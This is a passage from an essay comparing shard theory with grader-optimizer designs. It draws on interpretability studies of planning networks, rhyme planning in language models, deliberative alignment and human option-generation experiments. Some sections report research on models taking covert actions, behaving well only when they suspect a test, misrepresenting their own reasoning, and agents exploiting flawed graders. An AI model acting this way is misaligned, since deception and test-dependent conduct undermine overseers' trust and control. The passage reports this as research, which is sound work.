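They don't forecast the reward accurately, however. The network lost 0.1 points for each move in training, so a good forecast would rate a shorter route higher. The network usually takes the shorter route, but only because it builds routes one square at a time and a short one connects first. Researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the long one, although its six extra pushes would lose 0.6 points. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one had two, the network chose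 the short one.

A grader of finished plans would have preferred the seven-square route both times. The network compares routes by how strongly each has grown, which is more like a race than grading. An engineer also couldn't replace its scoring while leaving the drafts alone, because the network uses the same number to rank a route and to generate it.

The suppression is still a judgment on an unfinished plan, which fits Turner's remark that shards "grade and modify plans" better than the view that values only direct attention. But much of it depends on whether a push is possible, which is a matter for a world model. Training rewarded putting boxes on targets, and half of the routes begin at the targets, so the closest thing to a value in this network acts at the first step, by starting draft plans.

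The network also contains a more familiar kind of grader, a second output that forecasts the total reward from the current position. Taufeeque and colleagues think it makes this forecast roughly by counting the active squares in the route channels. If so, it grades plans that the network has already made. The training algorithm uses the forecast to adjust the network, but the forecast is not used to pick moves.

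Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals by its own internal reasoning. Taufeeque's team thinks the network follows a slightly different goal from the one training rewarded, because it favours whichever route connects first, though the difference is harmless in Sokoban.

### The mouse and the cheese

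Turner had stopped writing theory by the time this work came out. He explained in a forum comment that he had burned out and felt he was failing to get his intuitions across. Theory also seemed less important to him because he hadn't confirmed some of his basic suspicions by experiment, such as that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He decided to get empirical results instead, and he said he later found evidence for that suspicion in a maze-solving network.

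In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, studied a network that another team had trained to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers describe this as pursuing several goals that depend on context. They identified eleven channels in the network that track where the cheese is, and by changing them they could partly control where the mouse went.

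In an earlier forum post of the same title, the team reported that they could draw the mouse to a nearby spot of their choosing by raising one activation out of tens of thousands. This worked reliably for spots in the upper right and less well elsewhere. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) later found that editing all the cheese channels worked better than editing one, and that success fell as mazes grew. It was also harder to pull the mouse far from its usual path between the bottom-left and top-right corners.

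Turner thought his team had found the shards they were looking for. The results do support the idea that one network can hold a pull towards cheese and a pull towards a corner, with the maze affecting which wins. They provide much less evidence about planning. One reader asked why the team called a cheese channel part of the mouse's motivation, when it might simply record where the cheese is. A planner that graded complete routes would also go to the wrong place if someone edited its belief about the cheese's location. Unlike the Sokoban studies, the experiments didn't recover a drafted route, so they leave open whether the network drafts routes at all, and whether a value shapes those routes or grades them once they are finished.

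### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models produce text one token at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, plans beyond the next word. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

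The features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" feature made a comparison more likely, which helps explain "like a". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also forced a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the new word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

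The model has two candidate last words active at once, and the winner then shapes the line. It doesn't write two full lines and keep the better one. Ruth would plan like this if she settled on lunch at the fish place and then drafted a morning that ended near it. The experiment doesn't show why "rabbit" wins, and the strength of each word's feature could be read as a score. The rhyme is also required by the poem's form and isn't something the model cares about, so the case shows only that a goal can shape text before it is finished.

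*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of planning. In forward planning, something inside the model causes it to produce a particular word later. In backward planning, the same thing also makes the model choose earlier words that fit the planned one. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" instead of "a", a model has to have "accountant" ready. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest was consistently good at choosing "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models write "an" less often.

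Couplets were harder for the models. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words before the rhyme hardly changed to suit it. With the new rhyme still forced, a model produced it about as often after its original second line as after the one it had written for the new rhyme. These models mostly begin the second line with little plan, then look back to the first line for the rhyme as they near the end. In a few couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

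Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and shifted the activations of a single token at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word, then had the model complete the rest. Every model produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. The models recovered the new rhyme from lines written after the shift about as often as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines.

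Both results can be right. Maar and colleagues ask whether a line's words make its rhyme more likely at all, while Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the new line makes the rhyme easier to produce when something is already forcing it. A strong push towards a rhyme could hide a small effect from the words.

Where in the text an intervention works also matters. At the last word of the first line, a model stores the sound it has to rhyme with. Changing the activations there is like changing the word itself, so it would affect even a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment. An effect at the line break would be better evidence that the model has already worked something out. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a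 poem with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched, ending up to 63% of its lines on the other rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had the information at the line break but barely used it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no rhyme plan at the line break in four small open models. In one of them, Gemma 2 2B, he injected a feature for another rhyming word there. The word appeared at the start of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the end of the line didn't follow the injected rhyme. He then replaced the whole state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Either models this small don't plan a rhyme in advance, or they store the plan somewhere his tests didn't reach.

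Together, these experiments show that some models can plan towards a rhyme and many cannot. Size helps but doesn't fully determine which models can. A model with 27 billion parameters uses the line break and one with 70 billion does not, although probes alone would have suggested that both do.

### Training a model to reason from written rules

A rhyme comes from the poem, whereas developers deliberately train values into language models. One method gives those values a place in the text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI introduced it in December 2024 under the name deliberative alignment, and it works roughly like this:

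1. The developers write out rules for difficult requests, for instance on when to help with a question about drugs.
2. A model that has the rules in front of it answers many such requests, reasoning from the rules as it goes.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, marks the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
4. They train the model on these examples with the rules removed, so that it learns to recall them unprompted.
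5. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the second model rewards good answers without seeing the reasoning behind them.

This training uses grading throughout, but the finished model can write "this request asks for help with forging a document, and the rules say to refuse" and then refuse, without producing several answers and scoring them. The rule shapes the next sentence of the reasoning, much as Ruth's concern shapes her next thought. The model may also use a rule to check a draft it has already begun, so this kind of reasoning mixes steering with evaluation.

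In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, applied the method to covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. They trained two models to reason from principles against it. In tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The principles may account for only part of the fall, because the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that such thoughts make covert actions less likely.

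Anthropic researchers later tried a less direct method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal representations for words that a model is ready to say, and reports that the model also uses them when it reasons silently. If that is right, training what a model would say about a situation should change how it thinks in that situation. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, but never trained it to act on them. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared while it worked, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

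This is the clearest case of a trained value acting in a language model while the model is still working out what to do. When the researchers removed the representations, the behaviour slipped back, so they have evidence about the running model as well as its training. The experiment doesn't show whether "honest" made some options less likely to arise or helped the model reject them once they had arisen.

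### Options that models reject and options that never come up

Shard theory predicts that a well-trained agent will rarely think of certain plans. To test this, researchers have to determine whether a model considered a bad option and rejected it or never thought of it.

In the Sokoban network, the blocked route appears in the activations, then weakens and disappears, so the network drafted the route and rejected it. The wall in that level can affect the plan only once the plan has reached it. Foster's imagined shard against spiders has the same limit, because it can act only once a line of thought has reached spiders.

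For language models, the usual evidence is their written reasoning. If a model writes that it could delete a failing test and then fixes the bug instead, it generated the option and rejected it. If the reasoning never mentions deletion, the model may not have generated the option, or it may have rejected it without writing that down. Refusals help little because the user has already raised the bad option by asking for it. Long tasks in which the model has to come up with the shortcut by itself are a better test.

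Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a false account of its method when Anthropic's researchers asked it for 36 + 59. Internally, one path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones and carried the 1.

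Looking inside the model recovers some of what the text leaves out. The Anthropic researchers who studied silent reasoning found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" among a model's internal representations when its output contained nothing similar. In some tests they also found words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised it was being tested. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had not before. Its good conduct in those tests had depended partly on its suspicion that the situation wasn't real, so it was still capable of choosing the bad option.

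Their tool finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many plans would take a sentence to describe. If the tool doesn't find a bad plan, one may still have come up in a form it can't detect.

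## Do people's values decide which options come to mind?

People, unlike networks, can tell researchers roughly which options they considered. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) gave people a decision to make and then asked them to list everything that had come to mind, including ideas they had rejected immediately. People typically listed two to four options. Psychologists use the term "consideration set" for the few options that come to mind before a choice.

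Morris and colleagues suspected that one kind of value determines which options people consider and another determines which of those they choose. Cached value is a stored estimate of how good something has been in the past, such as "steak is good". It takes almost no effort to use, but it doesn't reflect present circumstances. Current value is a person's estimate of how good something is in the present situation, such as "steak is a bad idea because the guest is vegetarian".

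Their simulations show why a mind might divide the work like this. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions and has 1,025 units of time. Calculating an action's current value takes 1 unit, and carrying out an action takes 25. If the agent calculates all 1,000 values, it has time to act only once. If it relies only on cached value, it can act 41 times, but often badly. If it calculates the current values of the five actions with the highest cached values and takes the best of them, it can act 34 times and choose better actions. Whenever cached and current value were imperfectly correlated, the ideal number of actions to consider was between 2 and 12.

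### Cooking for a friend on crutches

In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needs a lot of chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed the foods that had come to mind and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited that night. They rated 66% of the listed foods above the middle of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, the figures were 49% and 33%. They rated 85% of the foods they chose above the middle for suitability and 3% below it. General liking had no significant effect on which of the listed foods they chose.

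The second experiment resembles Ruth's Saturday. Ninety people planned a dinner for a friend who was on crutches, was allergic to seeds and disliked moist or chewy food. They would not eat any of the dinner themselves. Even so, how much they generally liked a food was more than three times as strong a predictor of whether it came to mind as how well it suited the friend. Suitability then determined which food they chose.

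This is awkward for the steering account of Ruth, because it suggests that the outings she has enjoyed will come to mind first, and that her concern for her friend's knee will mainly affect which of them she chooses. Suitability did have a modest effect on which foods people thought of, perhaps because they could search their memories for dry or crispy ones. But the participants learned of the friend's needs just before planning the dinner. If Ruth's friend has had a bad knee for years, Ruth may have learned to think of benches without trying. Shard theorists are mainly concerned with values that people have practiced this much.

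People also eat foods more often when they like them, so the results might reflect habit rather than value. In a third experiment, Morris and colleagues therefore asked how often people ate each food. Liking predicted what came to mind nearly three times as strongly as frequency did.

### Months of the year

Ratings of familiar foods can't establish that liking a food makes it come to mind. Morris and colleagues therefore created new values by randomly making each month of the year worth between 1 and 12 points. Participants learned these values through 132 choices between pairs of months. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (May is the best answer). They knew that the points no longer mattered.

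The points still affected which months came to mind. In three experiments with more than 1,000 people in total, the odds of thinking of a month worth 12 points were about 1.3 to 1.4 times the odds for a month worth 1 point. After a month came to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it. The effect on generation is small, but because the points were assigned at random, it is good evidence that past reward makes options more likely to come to mind. This is close to the shard theorists' account of the baby and the juice, in which reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

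The results for bad options fit shard theory less well. The very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones. In a larger experiment, some participants learned only months that lost them points, and for them a month's value had no significant effect on whether it came to mind. Foster's imagined shard against spiders makes thoughts of spiders less likely to continue, but these experiments provide little support for the further idea that bad past outcomes keep an option from coming to mind at all.

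Morris and colleagues also asked people to think of bad options, such as the meal they would least want if someone offered to cook them dinner. People looking for a bad meal were more than six times as likely to think of one they liked as people looking for a good meal were to think of one they disliked. This may be because people know more foods they like than foods they don't. A version with months avoids that problem and showed the same pattern, but the researchers found a significant effect in only one of two runs and call the result preliminary. If the result holds up, people can't easily change which options come to mind to suit a new goal, even one as simple as finding the worst option.

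Value is only one influence on what comes to mind. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) reports on work by Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips with more than 2,000 people, which suggests that what people think of isn't determined only by what is common or well liked. According to PhilLab's *Latest Works*, a page from Phillips's research group, people think of the members of a category that rank high on the features relevant to that category.

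In the simulations, the agent ranks all 1,000 actions by cached value and takes the top few. Its generator is therefore a fast grader applied to every action, and a slow grader then evaluates the few it selects. A hungry person presumably doesn't rank every food in the world, but Annemarie Kalis and colleagues had pointed out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013) that the options people generate already carry an "evaluative load". For example, people listing what they could do tonight don't include buying eight cans of tomatoes. Kalis and colleagues thought that some evaluation might happen during generation itself, perhaps as a result of reward learning.

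### Immoral acts that seem impossible

A person whose car breaks down on the way to the airport could call a friend, hail a taxi or hijack the next car. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, investigated whether people treat options like the hijacking as possible. Participants read short stories about such problems and judged whether various solutions were possible. Phillips describes the design in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (TheScienceBreaker). Of the 144 solutions, some were ordinary, some physically impossible (levitating to the airport), some immoral and some irrational (selling the car in exchange for a ride). Half of the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had time to reflect.

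Both groups considered ordinary solutions possible. People with time to reflect rarely called immoral or irrational solutions impossible, but those who had to hurry did so almost 40% of the time. For immoral acts alone, Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports a quarter with time and as many as half without. Imperfect Cognitions (2017) reports that rushed participants rejected irrational acts less often than immoral ones, which may explain the lower combined figure. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*.

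The pattern also appeared when Phillips and Cushman asked what someone "could" or "might" do. People's judgments about whether someone had been forced to act followed the quick sense of what was possible rather than the considered one. Cushman suggests that not seeing bad acts as possible makes it easier to behave well, because an act that someone admits is possible "might start to feel pretty tempting".

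The experiment is only indirect evidence about which options come to mind. Participants had read about the hijacking, so they didn't have to think of it themselves, and they were judging what a character in a story could do. Someone who pressed "impossible" within 1.5 seconds may have quickly graded the hijacking as a bad idea. The results are consistent with hijacking rarely coming to mind, but they don't show how often stranded drivers think of it.

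### The train yard

Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, looked for good plans that people fail to think of. They built a computer game set in a train yard. Each grid had cargo, a train and a switch, and the player had five moves. Pushing a high-value piece of cargo onto its target earned two points, and pushing a low-value piece earned one. The train moved one square per turn in a straight line unless the player flipped the switch, which made it change direction. If the train hit a piece of cargo, it stopped and the player lost that piece's value. A player hit by the train lost four points.

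The researchers recruited 364 people for the first experiment and excluded 109 who didn't finish or who scored below zero in training. The remaining 255 played 60 training rounds and 50 test rounds. In 47% of the training problems, the best plan was to push cargo onto its target. In 25% it was to switch the train away from cargo, and in 20% to push cargo out of the train's path. In the other 8%, nothing could prevent a collision. The researchers withheld two types of problem until the test:

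- In a switch sacrifice, the best plan is to turn the train away from a high-value piece and into a low-value one.
- In a push sacrifice, the best plan is to push a low-value piece in front of the train, which stops it before it hits a high-value one.

Both sacrifices lose one point to save two. In the first experiment, players had to wait seven seconds before each test problem. A second experiment, with 136 players after exclusions, compared a seven-second wait with a seven-second limit for the whole round. The table gives the share of problems solved.

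| Problem type | In training? | First experiment | Second, with a wait | Second, with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cargo onto target | Yes | 94.0% | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Switch train away from cargo | Yes | 96.0% | 95.5% | 87.6% |
| Switch sacrifice | No | 94.5% | 96.3% | 84.3% |
| Push sacrifice | No | 62.5% | 59.7% | 36.9% |

Both sacrifices were new to the players, but they had trouble only with the push. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training. Players had often gained by switching a train away from cargo but had only ever lost points by pushing cargo into a train's path, so switching came to mind and pushing did not.

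### A network that misses the same plan

The researchers then built a planner with two parts, much as AlphaZero combines a learned policy with search. The first part, a neural network trained on 200,000 problems of the types that people had practised, estimated the value of each next move. The second part simulated sequences of five moves using the exact rules of the game and corrected the estimates. It started from the network's estimates, so it mostly simulated sequences that the network rated highly.

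With few simulations, this planner did much worse on push sacrifices than on anything else, and the gap shrank as the number of simulations rose. When the researchers removed the network's estimates, the planner no longer did especially badly on push sacrifices. The network had overrated the switch, so the planner simulated it early. The simulations lowered the estimate, but the planner still chose the switch because it was the best option available. The network had underrated the push, so the planner often didn't simulate it, which left the mistake uncorrected.

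Zhang and colleagues also compared how well three models fit people's choices on the two kinds of sacrifice, with lower scores meaning a better fit. The planner that combines simulation with the network scored 47,104, simulation alone scored 47,279, and the network alone scored 52,324. A gap of 10 already counts as strong evidence. People therefore seem to work out the consequences of their options as well as relying on learned hunches.

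### Never considered, or considered and rejected?

A player who misses a push sacrifice may have considered and rejected it, or may never have thought of it. Zhang and colleagues infer that most of these players never thought of it.

The rules are simple and nothing happens by chance, so anyone who works out what the push does will see that it saves the more valuable piece. After solving one push sacrifice, players were 12.8 percentage points more likely to solve later ones, beyond their steady improvement with practice. There was no such jump for switch sacrifices. One would expect this pattern if the first successful push gave players a new idea. Players willingly sacrificed cargo with the switch, so a reluctance to sacrifice can't explain the failures. Extra time also helped more with push sacrifices than with any other problem. Seven more seconds would help someone who needed to come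 up with another option, but not someone who misunderstood the scoring.

The argument from time is weaker than it looks. Waiting raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for push sacrifices and 12 for switch sacrifices, but without waiting, players failed far more often on push sacrifices. Waiting eliminated about 36% of the failures on push sacrifices and 76% of those on switch sacrifices.

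A third experiment raises a different doubt, because players missed most push sacrifices even without training. The researchers excluded 202 of 600 recruits, trained only some of the remaining players, and gave all of them a time limit. Training raised success on switch sacrifices from 53% to 66%, so experience does help good options come to mind. But success on push sacrifices was 16% without training and 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people bring a lifetime's experience of avoiding collisions to the game. That is plausible, but it means that people already missed the push before the experiment, whereas the network learned to miss it during training.

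Whether an option was considered also depends on what counts as considering it. The network scores every available move, including the push. When it "fails to consider" the push, it has given that move a low score and the planner hasn't simulated what would follow. A player might likewise picture the push for an instant, feel that it is a bad idea and drop it before working out the consequences, as Byrnes's model of the brain would predict. The players' scores can't distinguish this from the push never coming to mind.

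*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes a task in which people made a series of two-way choices, each bringing a gain or a loss. The best route required accepting large losses at the start. People explored several routes but abandoned the unpromising ones early. The review also mentions a dispute about the distinction between planning and using cached values, on which much of this research relies. Some researchers argue that what looks like planning could come from sophisticated cached values, and others that apparent reliance on cached values could be planning with mistaken assumptions.

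Values therefore affect which options come to mind, as shard theorists claim, but people also evaluate those options before choosing. In the dental-surgery experiment, about a third of the foods that came to mind suited the situation poorly, and people chose almost none of those for dinner. The train-yard players show that when past value guides which options come to mind, people can also fail to think of a harmless and useful sacrifice.

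### Silenced considerations and unthinkable acts

Some philosophers had already argued that good character shows in what a person doesn't weigh. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst, 2022) defends John McDowell's 1978 argument that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. Suppose a virtuous woman finds a wallet full of cash. On McDowell's view, the money gives her no reason to keep the wallet, whereas on the ordinary view it gives her a reason, but honesty gives her a stronger one to return it.

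Haug (2022) explains in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* that McDowell thought only silencing could separate virtue from self-control, since a self-controlled person feels the pull of the money and resists it. Some virtue ethicists reject the idea, and one worry, discussed in Liberti's *Virtue and Continence*, is that a virtuous person would then suffer no genuine loss when she gives up something valuable. Liberti also describes Denise Vigani's defence, that a virtuous person's moral outlook affects how she represents the situation in the first place. This comes close to shard theory's claim that values steer attention. But a silenced consideration can still come to mind. The woman may notice that the wallet holds two hundred pounds without treating this as a reason to keep it.

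Bernard Williams went further in *Utilitarianism*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. He observed that a person may regard some acts as unthinkable, so that even treating them as alternatives to weigh would seem dishonourable or absurd. Harry Frankfurt described a different limit. In one of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and then finds that she can't do it. Her love stops her only when she has to act, after she has considered the option and judged it best. A value can therefore rule out an act after the planning is over, which neither the steering nor the grading picture of Ruth includes.

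Failing to think of an option isn't always a defect. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* (2020), which draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, gives the example of someone with free time who considers a walk, a film or a visit to a friend. They don't consider burning parked cars or mocking homeless people, and nobody would normally accuse them of lacking imagination. People also seem to think that what comes to mind reveals character. In *Inverse option generation*, Jane Acierno and colleagues found that people infer what someone values from the options that occur to that person, even the ones they don't choose.

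### Meat or dairy, spicy or mild

Before people can generate or grade options, they have to divide up the possibilities. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that these divisions are part of what a person values. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "Should I have meat or dairy?", which leads to different meals than asking "Should I have something spicy?" Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because she still holds some of her old values in how she sees her choices.

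People's divisions of this kind come from language, culture and past commitments as well as from what they want. Native French speakers, for instance, are more likely than German speakers to see a new event begin when someone in a video changes direction, and French tends to use a new verb at such a point. Aronowitz accepts that for some artificial agents, such divisions merely reflect the agent's goal. If an engineer builds one robot to trim the hedges of a maze and another to find the way out, the first needs to represent the height of the hedges and the second needs only a floor plan. The engineer works out each representation from the robot's goal, so the representation contains no values of its own.

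Hamza, another of Aronowitz's characters, always picks the best option for birds from those he considers. When he shops for windows, he asks only whether to buy single or double panes, although he knows that visible coatings matter much more to birds. He grades his options correctly by his own standards but still buys the wrong windows. On the ordinary view, he cares fully about birds and has organised the decision badly. She thinks that if he does this consistently, he is ambivalent about birds.

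Aronowitz's argument supports the shard picture more deeply than the experiments on food and months do. If it is right, changing how a person scores options could not replace all of their values, because some of those values lie in which options they distinguish. A critic can reply that Hamza has an ordinary planning failure, and calling it ambivalence only stretches the word "value". Aronowitz knows of no study of whether people's past values survive in how they now divide up choices, as Masha's do. She also imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his bird-loving brother's way of dividing up choices. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will find this intuitive.

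## Do values built into the generator escape Goodhart's law?

Past rewards influence which options come to mind, and rewards can mislead. Suppose Ruth learned what suits her friend from the friend's remarks on the way home. The friend is polite, and whenever lunch was good she says it was a lovely day, even if she limped through most of it. After twenty outings, good restaurants come to Ruth's mind first, including one at the top of a steep lane. Ruth's mistaken idea of her friend's comfort shapes the plans she drafts, even though she isn't looking for plans that exploit the mistake.

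Errors in a measure can therefore do damage during both training and planning. Training can reward behaviour that the training score overrates, so that the generator learns to produce more of it. Later, while planning, an agent can search for plans that its grader overrates, as evaluation-child did when he found the scribbles on the blackboard. Shard theorists have a good argument about planning, but the training problem is harder for them to answer, and most of the experiments on over-optimization are about training.

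### While the agent plans

Turner's diamond agent gains nothing from a mistake in its idea of a diamond, so it has no reason to look for such mistakes. It may still overrate a plan by accident, sometimes seriously, but Turner thinks happening on a small error is very different from searching for the largest error it can find.

Foster argued that an engineer who builds a grader-optimizer should expect one part of the program to search another part for exploitable bugs, even if training went exactly as intended. An engineer who builds a values-executor has no reason to expect this, because the agent has one aim and no separate grader to deceive.

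Foster also compared what developers have to get right in each case. With a grader-optimizer, they need an agent that cares about the grader's output and a grader that no plan the agent can think of will fool. With a values-executor, they need only an agent that cares about diamonds. That agent might sometimes mistake cubic zirconia for diamond, but it would want to get better at telling them apart. Foster expected the objection that he was assuming without justification that the agent had learned the right concept of a diamond. He replied that a grader-optimizer must also learn the right concept of its grader, and he saw no reason why one concept should be much harder to learn than the other.

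If the agent does have the right value, this argument works. Whether training would give it the right value is a separate matter.

### How the agent came by its value

Foster distinguished between how the mind that developers want would operate and how they could get such a mind. He pointed out that Turner's essay was about the first question, and that developers face the problem of training whichever design they choose, since training can produce a flawed grader too.

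Shah replied that people care about what the finished system does, which depends on both. His example is a boy he calls almost-value-child, whose mother tries to make him care about working hard and behaving well. The boy instead comes to care about doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He sincerely pursues a value that is slightly off, without looking for flaws in his mother's judgment.

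An AI could go wrong in the same way. If its trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced the pictures, the AI may acquire a shard for pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, which did lead to diamonds at the time, and later find that the AI covers everything in clear quartz. Turner had argued that a value survives the loss of a few of its rules. Shah accepted that but worried about a value whose parts all work but that is aimed at the wrong thing.

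He was equally unmoved by the observation that real minds consider only two or three plans. A short list makes an agent safer only if there is something reassuring about how the plans got onto it, and Shah went through the possible reasons:

- The agent might consider only plans that resemble ones people have already tried. Shah thought this would help for a while, but eventually people will want very novel plans.
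- The plans might all come from a safe subset. He wanted to know what the subset was and why the agent would stay inside it.
- The agent's values might select the plans. That brings back the question of how it got the right values.
- Nothing might be selecting the plans very strongly. In that case, he thought, the agent probably isn't very capable.

Turner thought these arguments about selection were too vague and blurred the difference between a design that nearly always fails and one that has ordinary difficulties. He argued that even if training produced a grader that truly cared about diamonds and an agent that truly cared about the grader's verdict, the result would not be an agent that makes diamonds. He also denied that an agent needs perfect values, and thought an AI with Shah's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values Shah would hold after long reflection.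 Shah agreed on this point but worried about the gap between the values trainers mean to instil and those they actually instil.

Shah's most general argument was that both designs need accurate judgments of the agent's behaviour, because trainers give an agent a value by rewarding the right behaviour. If trainers can judge behaviour accurately, they have a grader that is hard to fool, so they already meet the extra requirement that Foster counted against grader-optimizers. Shah called this argument loose. Perhaps judgments that are 80% of the way to reliable are enough to instil a value, while a grader that an agent is trying to fool would need to be more than 99% of the way there.

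Turner believes something close to this. Trainers only have to catch the ordinary mistakes an agent makes early in training, whereas a grader has to evaluate plans that a clever grader-optimizer chose because they fool the grader. How much easier the trainers' job is depends on how hard training itself searches for flaws in their judgments.

Foster and Shah ended closer to agreement than they began. Foster hoped that researchers would learn to read an agent's reasons from its internal workings and so reinforce only the thoughts they wanted, even when its plans were too complex to judge. Shah said he would count this as accurate evaluation. Foster still found values-executors more promising on balance, though not obviously so. Shah leaned the other way for cases in which people don't yet know what they want, such as an AI that helps them do philosophy to find out. A grader can lead the agent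 to investigate what they want, but a value has to be settled when it is instilled.

### A conflict moved off-stage

Byrnes had a related objection. Suppose he wants diamonds and tries to build an AI that wants them too. With a grader, the AI looks for plans that the grader counts as yielding diamonds, and some of these may not yield what Byrnes means by the word. With a value built in, the AI pursues diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding may also differ from his. In both cases Byrnes would say that the AI had found a loophole, while the AI would think it had just found a clever way to make diamonds. In the second case, two parts of the AI no longer conflict with each other, but the AI still conflicts with its designer, a conflict Byrnes described as "just off-stage".

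Turner replied that a child who orders a mocha because they like it isn't looking for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. He accepted that an AI that wants paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for people, but he attributed this to competition for resources and power, not to the optimizer's curse.

Foster argued that a values-executor has no incentive to widen the gap between its values and ours. It is no more drawn to things that are good by its values and bad by ours than to things that are good by both. If anything, it has a reason to keep its values from drifting, because if they changed, it would stop pursuing what it wants now.

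Shah then rewrote Foster's paragraph to describe a grader-optimizer and asked which sentence had become false. A grader-optimizer doesn't care whether its grader is wrong about real diamonds, and it has no reason to make the grader worse. Foster replied that the grader-optimizer decides by considering how the grader would rate a plan, while the other agent considers whether the plan will produce diamonds.

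Foster is right about the incentive, but a gap between an AI's value and the intended one can do harm without widening. In a jeweller's workshop where every pretty, transparent rock is a diamond, the AI that values such rocks serves its designer perfectly. If it is put in charge of a budget that buys either one diamond or ten thousand pieces of quartz, it will buy the quartz. Its value hasn't changed and it has fooled nobody, but it now has options that it lacked in the workshop. Still, there is a difference of degree in the shard theorists' favour. An agent that searches for errors will tend to find the worst one within reach, whereas an agent with a slightly different value ends up wherever that value leads, which may do little harm.

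### What a faulty training score costs

A simple model shows how training can build a score's errors into a generator. Let V be a plan's true value and E the error in the training score, so that the score is S = V + E. Among the plans that the untrained generator drafts, suppose V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training with a KL penalty would ideally tilt the generator by exp(b × S), where a larger b means that the score counts for more. The effect takes four steps to work out:

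1. Because the score is a sum, exp(b × S) = exp(b × V) × exp(b × E). Tilting by the score therefore tilts V and E separately.
2. Under the normal distribution, the probability of a true value v is proportional to exp(−v²/2). Multiplying this by exp(b × v) gives exp(−(v − b)²/2), apart from a constant. This is a normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean has moved from 0 to b.
3. The same happens to E. The average score therefore rises by 2b, of which half is true value and half is error.
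4. The log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of v is b × v − b²/2, and under the new distribution this averages b²/2. That is the KL divergence for V. E adds the same amount, so the total is b².

The last column below gives the true value that a score with no errors would have achieved at the same KL divergence.

| b | KL divergence | Average score | Average true value | True value with a perfect score |
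|---|---|---|---|---|
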